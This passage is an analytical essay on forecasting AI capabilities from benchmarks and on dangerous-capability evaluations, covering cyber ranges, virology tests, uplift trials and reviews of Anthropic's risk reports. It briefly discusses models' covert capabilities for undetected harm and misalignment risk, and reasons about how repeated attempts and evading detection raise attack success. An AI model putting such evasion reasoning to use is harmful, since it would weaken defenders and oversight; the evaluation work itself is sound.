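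The real benchmarks fit this pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, the changed questions were about 26% of the text questions and about 33% of those GPT-5.2 failed. The difference is small because the model still failed most of the valid questions. On SWE-bench Verified, the 82 known flawed tasks were 16% of the benchmark but 59% of the tasks that o3 had trouble with. The true share of flawed tasks in the benchmark may be higher than 16%, because OpenAI did not review the tasks that o3 solved consistently.

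At most eight of the ten unsolved items are flawed. If the model had memorised the expected answers to five of the flawed items, as may happen on SWE-bench Verified, only three of the unsolved items would be flawed. The other seven would be valid, and the model would have solved 85 of the 92 valid items, or 92%. A model that scores 90% could therefore have left anywhere from two to ten valid items unsolved.

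A benchmark-wide error estimate can't show which of these cases is true, so someone has to check the ten items, ideally a person who can solve them without the answer key. The items most worth checking are those the best models consistently fail, especially if several models independently give the same answer. Evaluators can then give the model more attempts, larger budgets and better tools on the valid items to find out whether it can sometimes solve them.

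## Do forecasts improve when they use difficulty instead of the average score?

Methods that account for difficulty have predicted other measures of AI ability better than average scores have. Their forecasts for 2026 ranged from a few weeks early to more than a year late. The choice of past trend mattered at least as much as the choice of scale.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Individual benchmarks saturate, so a long trend has to combine several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with an equation much like that of the two-parameter IRT model:

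score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method, but sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

The slope describes how widely a benchmark's items are spread in difficulty, with a lower slope meaning a wider spread. In the units of the original paper, the best models gain about 0.55 a year. That gain raises a score from 50% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 4, but only to 63% on one with a slope of 1.

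Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but they overlap enough to link old models to new ones. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

The equation uses average scores because results for individual items are not available for many benchmarks. It corrects for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, but it assumes that the difficulties of the items within each one are spread symmetrically around D. The long-tailed benchmark described earlier, with 90 items of similar difficulty and 10 much harder ones, breaks this assumption. The tail would have little effect on a forecast of the index, because the index relies on harder benchmarks once models have solved the first 90 items. But a forecast of when models will finish that benchmark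 could be years too early.

The difficulty estimates are also least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard the newest ones are, because few models had scored well on them. Nearly all the data came from the flat bottom of the curve, where a large change in difficulty hardly changes the score.

### Forecasts and false alarms

Ho and colleagues extended the trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028, which gives a capability of about 4.4. To make this number easier to interpret, they related capability to METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time:

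time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The forecast time horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are probably 168-hour weeks, since the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work, for a capability of 4.4.

They also tested the method on past data. A straight line fitted in September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a record after that date was one of the new reasoning models, whose arrival could not have been predicted from the line.

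The later ECI data allow another check. Epoch AI lists nine record scores between September 2024 and December 2025. A straight line fitted to them predicts 159.0 for April 23, 2026 and 160.7 for June 9. The actual records on those dates were 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) and 162.5 (Claude Fable 5). The line reaches those scores about eleven and seven weeks late, respectively. A forecast made at the time would have been a little less accurate, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive.

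After June the error reversed. No model in the data through mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, so by September 1 the record was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's own trend line. The record rises in jumps as new models are released, so an error of two or three months in either direction is probably about the best we can expect from a straight-line forecast.

A common scale should also make it easier to notice when progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With realistic noise, their method detected the change within two to three months. But on artificial data with no speedup, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. If a forecaster initially saw a 20% chance that progress had doubled in speed, an alarm would raise that to only about 40%, even if the method never missed a real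 doubling.

On the real data, the method showed that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of Ho and colleagues' chosen threshold of two. Epoch AI later reported a similar increase of 90% for the ECI and a smaller one of 40% for METR's time horizons in October 2024. The speed-up is therefore fairly well established, though its size depends on the measure.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

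METR starts from how long its tasks take people. It runs each model about six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a time horizon of 8 hours would then succeed on 67% of 4-hour tasks, 33% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. Its "80% time horizon" is therefore 2 hours. METR reports both figures, because a company that wants to rely on a model needs it to succeed far more than half the time.

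The time a task takes people captures only part of what makes it hard for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's time horizon. Over six runs of each task, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all the tasks had been equally hard, with a 50% chance of success on each run, only about 3% of them would have had the same result in all six runs.

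*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined how the time humans take on a task relates to its difficulty for AI models, using 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that difficulty for models rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead estimated the shape of the curve from the data and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for models. It is therefore much easier for a model to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

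This is the same problem as a benchmark with many items at one level of difficulty. If difficulty barely rises over a range of task lengths, a slightly better model can get through the whole range and multiply its time horizon. METR's figures fit that account. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 57 minutes nine months later, an elevenfold increase. Over the next nine months, the increase to Claude Opus 4.5 was less than sixfold. On this account, the increase was smaller because models had left the range where a slight improvement greatly lengthens the time horizon, but someone who looked only at time horizons might have concluded that progress had slowed. The estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain part of the difference.

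### When models outrun the longest tasks

To place an upper limit on a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, it had few such tasks left. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

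New tasks help, but they also change the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision in January that raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how long the time horizon took to double before and after the revision:

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
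| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 did not change, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. Growth in the later periods looked faster on the new tasks because the estimates for GPT-4 fell by between 35% and 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2023 became a fifth shorter, but the confidence intervals for the old and new values overlap, so the change is within the expected error.

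People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the other 26. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one timed attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to try.

Errors in these estimates affect forecast dates less than they affect the time horizons themselves. If METR's times for its longest tasks are all double what they should be, a model's measured time horizon could also be double its true value. With a doubling time of four months, this would shift a forecast by about four months. The problem becomes serious if the errors grow with task length, because they would then change the trend's slope as well as its level.

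METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It includes tasks estimated to take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had forecast that AI would complete week-long tasks in 2027.

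### Human time without human testers

BRIDGE, the method of Liu and colleagues, is meant to put tasks on a human time scale without timing people on every new benchmark. It first estimates each task's difficulty by fitting the two-parameter IRT model to the successes and failures of many AI models, with results for about half of the possible model and task pairs. It then uses METR's 170 original tasks, whose human times are known, to convert difficulty into time. On those tasks, difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time.

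Liu and colleagues applied the same conversion to tasks from four other benchmarks. One of them, Cybench, consists of challenges from hacking competitions, with a record of how long the first successful team took on each. BRIDGE's estimate was between half and twice the recorded time for 92.3% of the challenges. A simpler method, based on the share of models that solved each challenge, gave times that were much too short. Two language models were asked to estimate the times from the challenge descriptions, and their estimates were generally too long.

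The 92.3% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The estimates explained only 45% of the variation in the recorded times, which suggests that most of the challenges took people similar amounts of time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, guessing the same typical time for every challenge would have been accurate to within a factor of two for about 81% of them.

Liu and colleagues also left out the Cybench challenges that no model had solved, because IRT cannot reliably estimate their difficulty. BRIDGE can therefore estimate how long the solved challenges would take people, but forecasting when models will solve the rest still requires human completion times or expert judgement.

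BRIDGE estimates that the best models had a time horizon of about two hours in late 2025, doubling roughly every six months. At 80% success, it is about 40 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which BRIDGE ranks first, was more than five hours. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the gap, since BRIDGE includes office work and machine learning competitions as well as programming.

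### Separate curves for easy and hard items

A forecaster can also keep using percentage scores but fit one curve to the easy items and another to the hard ones. This helps when the average combines items that models answer correctly almost every time with items they rarely solve.

In an invented example, a benchmark has 50 easy items of difficulty 0 and 50 hard items of difficulty 8. The Rasch model applies, and the best model's ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year. The last column shows a single logistic curve drawn through the average scores in years 0 and 2.

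| Year | Easy items | Hard items | Average score | Single-curve forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.03% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.2% | 44% | 44% |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 74% |
| 8 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 100% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

The single curve is 22 points too high in year 5 and reaches 75% about three years too early because it extends the rapid gains on easy items to the hard ones. A separate curve for each group would predict both correctly, because the odds of success grow at the same rate in each group.

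The second curve is hard to measure. In year 2 the model solves a hard item about once in 400 attempts. With one attempt per item, it would most likely solve none of the 50, and the forecaster would have no curve to extend. If the items are equally hard, the forecaster could conclude from 50 failures only that they are at least 2.8 units beyond the model, when the true distance is 6. With 32 attempts per item, the forecaster could expect about four successes in 1,600 attempts, which is enough for a rough estimate of the distance.

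The groups must also reflect how hard the items are for models. A forecaster who relied on FrontierMath's tiers would have expected Tier 4 to take longer than Tiers 1–3, but Claude Fable 5 did about equally well on both. Grouping items by models' past results avoids this problem, except that all the items no model has solved would end up in one group, regardless of how hard they are.

### Which forecasts came closest in 2026?

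METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra lets us compare several of these methods. Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 extended each published trend to September 1, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use. The METR forecasts start from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at 320 minutes, the January estimate, which METR later lowered to 293. The BRIDGE forecast starts from BRIDGE's own estimate of two hours. The forecast from Ho and colleagues starts from GPT-5 and uses their conversion formula. The last column gives the date each trend reaches 40 hours, or one working week.

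| Trend | Forecast for September 2026 | Reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 14 hours | June 2027 |
| METR, since 2023 | 24 hours | December 2026 |
| METR, since 2024 | 48 hours | August 2026 |
| Ho and colleagues | 27 hours | November 2026 |
| BRIDGE | 6 hours | January 2028 |

The trend since 2024 came closest, and METR's trend since 2019 was about nine months late. Both use the same tasks, models and unit, so their forecasts differ only because of how far back the forecaster looked. In early 2026 it was hard to know which trend to use, because the shorter one captured the recent acceleration but relied on fewer models, and a few unusually good ones could have made it too steep.

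BRIDGE was the furthest off, partly because it started from a lower estimate. It also predicted a threefold increase over the period, while METR's figures imply an increase of about 7.5 times. The comparison is rough because METR measured GPT-6 Astra on a new set of tasks, and the times for the longest tasks are estimates. If the true figure were 20 hours, the forecast based on data since 2023 would have been the most accurate.

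A forecast from a raw score would have done worse than most of these. The logistic curve drawn earlier through the July and December 2025 scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 reaches 88% nearly eight months after Claude Fable 5 did, or about four months after if we adjust the early scores for errors. Over the same period, the straight line through ECI scores was seven weeks late. This comparison uses one benchmark with two data points, and an index of many benchmarks is smoother anyway, so it does not show how large the advantage usually is.

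The published tests on held-out data suggest that using difficulty improves predictions, although none of them compares forecast dates directly. Ho and colleagues used 60% of the models in METR's data to relate their capability scores to time horizons, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. Their scores explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. GPQA Diamond reached 75%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models, which is too few to show that it predicts better.

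Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the shape of the curve matters once the scale is fixed. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, and scored each by its errors over the following six months. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best forecast on three of the four measures. Several curves that bend upwards did about equally well, so the data could not determine how fast long-term progress would be. The two-line forecast also benefits from hindsight, because someone in early 2024 would not have known that reasoning models were coming.

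A difficulty scale removes the error that arises because a benchmark has more items at some difficulty levels than at others. The forecaster still has to judge whether ability will keep growing at its recent rate.

### Objections to a single scale

All the methods except separate curves reduce a model to one number, although models differ in what they are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability implied, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Gemini models were stronger on GeoBench. The choice of benchmarks can also change which model leads. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the ECI in late 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first on BRIDGE.

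This objection is stronger for particular skills than for general progress. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks a hundred times, and the estimated yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. But one of the four measures in Epoch AI's test, based on unusual machine learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Someone forecasting a single skill should use a trend for that skill if there are enough results. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes hacking benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

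Another objection is that people design new benchmarks around the failures of current models. Suppose designers give the best model 200 candidate questions, each of which it has a 50% chance of solving, and keep the 100 or so that it fails. If they record those failures as the model's result, it scores 0% on the new benchmark. A later model of the same ability would score about 50%, and a method like the ECI would treat the difference as progress.

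Designers can prevent this by running the old model again on the finished benchmark, where it too would score about 50%, but forecasters can't always tell whether designers did so. The bias would be largest just after designers introduce many new benchmarks, so it could be mistaken for an acceleration in progress. It probably doesn't account for all of the acceleration in 2024, since METR also found one using tasks it had not collected in this way. But both measures depend on recently designed tasks, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

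Developers might also train models specifically for well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that AI companies report with ones they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is equivalent to less than three months of progress. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The most serious objection is that nearly all of these tasks have answers a program can check. Developers train models heavily on such tasks because automatic checks provide the feedback reinforcement learning needs. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured in mathematics and programming may not extend to work that is harder to grade. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked part of it.

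METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the failures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap in ordinary office work.

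These failures mean that a week-long time horizon applies only to well-specified tasks with checkable results. They don't show that progress on open-ended work is slow, because each is a single measurement. Like the early zeros on FrontierMath, a low score on a new kind of task is weak evidence of how far models are from doing it well. Until evaluators have repeated the judgement tasks with several generations of models, forecasters have no trend to extend for open-ended work, and the doubling time of 3.6 months is not a substitute.

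## When do the hardest tasks decide whether a capability is dangerous?

Before releasing a model, AI companies and outside evaluators test whether it could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The evidence that it couldn't comes from the tasks it fails, however many it passes, because a failure suggests that the model cannot do something the harm would require. Whether one failed task is enough to prevent harm depends on how the tasks fit together in an attack and how many times the attacker can try.

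### How a test can rule out a danger

Evaluators first identify something an attacker would need the model to do, such as taking over a company's network without human help. They then test the model on an easier version, such as an undefended simulated network. If the model fails even with good tools and a large computing budget, it would presumably fail at the real task too.

A model that fails a test may still have the dangerous capability. A small token budget or a poor prompt can make a capable model fail. Even without these problems, a few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do the task. The test may also be harder than the real task in a way its designers overlooked. For example, real attackers can choose the worst-protected victim and do some of the work themselves.

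If the model passes, evaluators can no longer use the test to argue that it lacks the dangerous capability, but they can't conclude that it has the capability either. A model that takes over an undefended network might still fail against a defended one, so evaluators need a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly relies on this kind of argument. Its case that misaligned models pose little risk begins with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

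### Chains and repeated attempts

Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model succeeds 95% of the time on nine of them and 1% of the time on the tenth. Its average score is 86%, but if the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack is

0.95⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0063,

or about 0.6%. The hardest step almost entirely determines the result, as a comparison of two possible improvements shows:

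| | Average score | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6% | 0.6% |
| Nine easier steps improve to 100% | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| Hardest step improves to 50% | 90.5% | 32% |

The two improvements add almost the same number of points to the average, but the first makes a successful attack 1.6 times as likely and the second makes it 50 times as likely.

A 0.6% chance is reassuring only if the attacker has few tries. With 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

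1 − (1 − 0.0063)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

Evaluators differ in which of these situations they measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the average result of single attempts at its simulated attacks, while OpenAI counts an exercise as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The model in this example would succeed in 0.6% of single attempts but have a 10% chance of passing OpenAI's test.

Attempts are roughly independent if they fail because of random slips or target unrelated systems, but not if the same obstacle causes every failure. Suppose the 1% success rate on the hardest step means the model always gets past one kind of defence in a hundred and never gets past the others. Five hundred attempts against one company then raise the chance of success only to 1%, because the company probably has a defence the model can't beat. But if the attacker tries 500 unrelated companies once each, the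 chance that at least one attack succeeds is 96% again. The model could therefore be very useful to a criminal who will accept any victim but nearly useless to a spy with a particular target.

Failed attempts can also be costly. Suppose each failure has a probability d of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign. If s is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of succeeding before exposure is

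s / (s + (1 − s)d).

If s is 0.63%, a 1% risk of exposure per failure reduces the attacker's chance of ever succeeding to 39%, and a 10% risk reduces it to 6%. Good detection can therefore protect a network even if it stops few individual attempts. In biology, a failed experiment can take weeks and use up scarce materials, so hardly anyone could make 500 attempts.

A person may also be able to do the step that the model can't. If an expert does the tenth step in the example, the model completes the other nine 63% of the time. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this danger.

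### Cybersecurity tests

Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges, tests separate tasks rather than a chain. Zhang, Perry and colleagues reported in *Cybench* (2024) that the fastest human teams had needed between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours per challenge. Without hints, no model solved any challenge that had taken those teams more than 11 minutes. The hardest challenge had therefore taken people over 130 times as long as the hardest one that models could solve. Although this gap looked like a wide margin of safety, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark by April 2026, about 20 months after the paper.

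AISI has built progressively harder tests since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI reports elsewhere that models first completed its expert-level tasks in 2025; these tasks typically require more than ten years of experience. Mythos Preview's success rate on them is 73%, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

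For chains, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The table combines results from AISI with those for Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, from *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026):

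| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | – |

The number of steps in a chain is a poor guide to its difficulty, since the 7-step range was harder for these models than the 32-step one. The average number of steps completed can also mislead. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, which is 1.7 times as far. But the strongest closed models completed the whole attack six or seven times as often as Kimi K3. A small difference in reliability can produce this gap. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 98.4% chance of success at each step to complete the attack 60% of the time, and a 93.1% chance to complete it 10% of the time.

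These results don't set a firm upper limit on what the models can do. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing budget without levelling off, so an attacker with more money might succeed at tasks the models failed in testing. AISI also noted that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, and it had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview before the one in the table.

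However, the ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company would be. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* quotes two limitations from AISI's paper: the networks had no active defenders, and the scores did not penalise models for triggering security alerts. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

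In a defended network, each alert could end the attack. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on several simulated networks and also found that the models left warning signals when defences were active. The models often failed on the long sequences of actions needed after the initial break-in, and their results varied greatly between runs. That variation would be a serious drawback for an attacker with one chance, but much less so for one who can try repeatedly without getting caught.

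### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Finding a vulnerability means noticing a weakness in a program, and exploiting it means working out how to make the program do something its owner has not allowed. An attacker has to complete both steps, in that order.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

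Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models were saturated, which hid this difference. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The gap became clear when evaluators tested the later version and harder benchmarks appeared. Percentage scores on the harder benchmarks also needed correction, because many items were impossible. On ExploitGym, for example, its designers estimated that only 60–70% of the 898 vulnerabilities allowed the kind of attack the test required.

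The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear because every benchmark for it was saturated, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had given companies up to $100 million in credits to search their own software with the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The model found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a program whose developers had already checked it with several AI tools.

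Searching for vulnerabilities suits repeated attempts, since a failed search usually wastes only computing time and many searches can run at once, so a large budget can make up for a fairly low success rate. Mythos Preview often succeeded at the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code they like, while earlier models rarely did. Exploiting flaws was thus harder for AI than finding them, and an improvement in exploitation matters more than the same number of points on a benchmark of finding flaws.

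### Biology tests

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many with images, about problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), who created the test, found that expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8%.

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and security experts, and forecasters with strong track records, when AI would match a top team of virologists on this test. Most respondents expected this to happen after 2030. A later comparison with human teams indicated that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Those respondents made the same kind of error as people who took low early scores on FrontierMath as a sign that progress would be slow.

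The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test. They considered the test result relevant to the danger, but still thought such an epidemic was unlikely in any given year.

Answering questions about laboratory problems is only one part of a chain that also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site tested how much AI helped beginners in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, for up to eight weeks. The tasks were harmless but resembled parts of the work needed to produce a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives these results:

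| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. Its members were no more likely to complete the whole sequence. We would expect this if AI helps with most steps but not the hardest one, but chance could also explain it, because only four people in one group and five in the other completed the sequence.

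The models in that trial are now more than a year old. AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had strict biological safeguards partly because it had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He gave no figures. The 2025 trial is therefore reasonable evidence about beginners using mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about current models. It also did not examine how much AI helps experts.

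### Can benchmarks still set an upper limit?

Some evaluators argue that fixed benchmarks are becoming less able to show what a model cannot do. Models now solve the hardest tasks faster than designers can produce new ones. For example, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. A new model may be able to do most of the tasks by the time they are ready.

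METR encountered this problem with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to get a quick upper limit. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's place in the overall trend and on observed weaknesses, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success. In November, Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of METR's next update that research-related capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

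Some tests are still unsaturated, such as CyScenarioBench, where models must carry out attacks from start to finish and Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs. But a test with room for higher scores doesn't necessarily set a useful upper limit on danger. If the chance of success were 36.7% on every attempt, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The result would be reassuring only if failures exposed the attacker or if most real targets were much harder than the test. The claim that benchmarks can no longer rule out danger is therefore most convincing where attempts are easy to repeat and failures carry no penalty. It is weaker for long attacks that a single mistake would end, provided evaluators have a test of the whole attack that models still fail nearly every time.

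Another approach is an uplift study, which compares what people can do with and without a model, as Active Site's trial did. This measures the danger more directly than a written test does, because participants do the steps that the model can't and face practical obstacles that the test leaves out.

These trials are slow, and often too small to detect an important effect. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate in Active Site's trial from 6% to 12%, a study of that size would have missed it about three times in four. Evaluators also can't ethically have volunteers make a real weapon, so they choose safer tasks and judge how well success would carry over to making one. The participants may be less skilled or less determined than a real attacker. As more people use AI at work, it also becomes harder to find a comparison group willing and able to do the tasks without it.

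### Reviews of Anthropic's low-risk claims

When models reach the top of benchmarks, companies turn to weaker evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. The model had reached the top of the automated tests that Anthropic had used to rule out this ability in earlier models, so the company relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had few participants and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

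METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations had since shown that the model couldn't do such work in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. A lack of such reports is evidence only after a model has been in use for some time, so it can't help a company decide whether to release the model.

In October, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report, on the danger that a model might itself pursue harmful goals. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably right that the risk from its July 2026 models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".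 METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing.

If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do something, that assurance no longer holds once it can. In terms of the ten-step example, Anthropic's models may have been safe because they still usually failed at one or two steps. A small improvement at those steps could greatly increase the risk while barely changing the average score.

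METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

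## How should forecasters of dangerous capabilities model the tasks still unsolved?

If a model is safe mainly because it fails certain tasks, forecasters need to estimate when it will stop failing them. Nobody has tested a complete method for this, but researchers have tested several of the parts.

### From a list of failures to a range of dates

A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Check every unsolved task for errors, and correct or remove the faulty ones. A broken task can otherwise look like a permanent limit on what models can do.
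2. Give the model more attempts, a larger budget and better tools on the tasks that remain. Even one success puts an upper limit on a task's difficulty.
3. Place each task on a scale whose unit comes from outside the test results, such as the time it takes a skilled person. Models' results can't place a task that no model has solved.
4. Choose a prior for how much harder or easier each task might be than the scale suggests, and repeat the forecast with other priors.
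5. Use the recent rate of progress to turn each task's difficulty into a range of dates.
6. Combine the dates according to what the harm requires. If an attack needs all of the abilities, the last date matters most. If any one of them is enough, the first does.

### A worked example

This example uses invented inputs. A benchmark has 20 tasks, and the best model solves 16 of them, up from 8 a year ago. Its time horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months. The four unsolved tasks take people 32, 64, 200 and 1,000 hours. If h is the time horizon now, t is the length of a task and T is the doubling time, the horizon reaches the task after

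T × log₂(t / h).

At that point the model has an even chance of solving a typical task of that length. The last column of the table shows when the model would solve each task, as forecast by a straight line through the two aggregate scores, 40% and 80%.

| Human time | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 6 months | Straight line through the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 4 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
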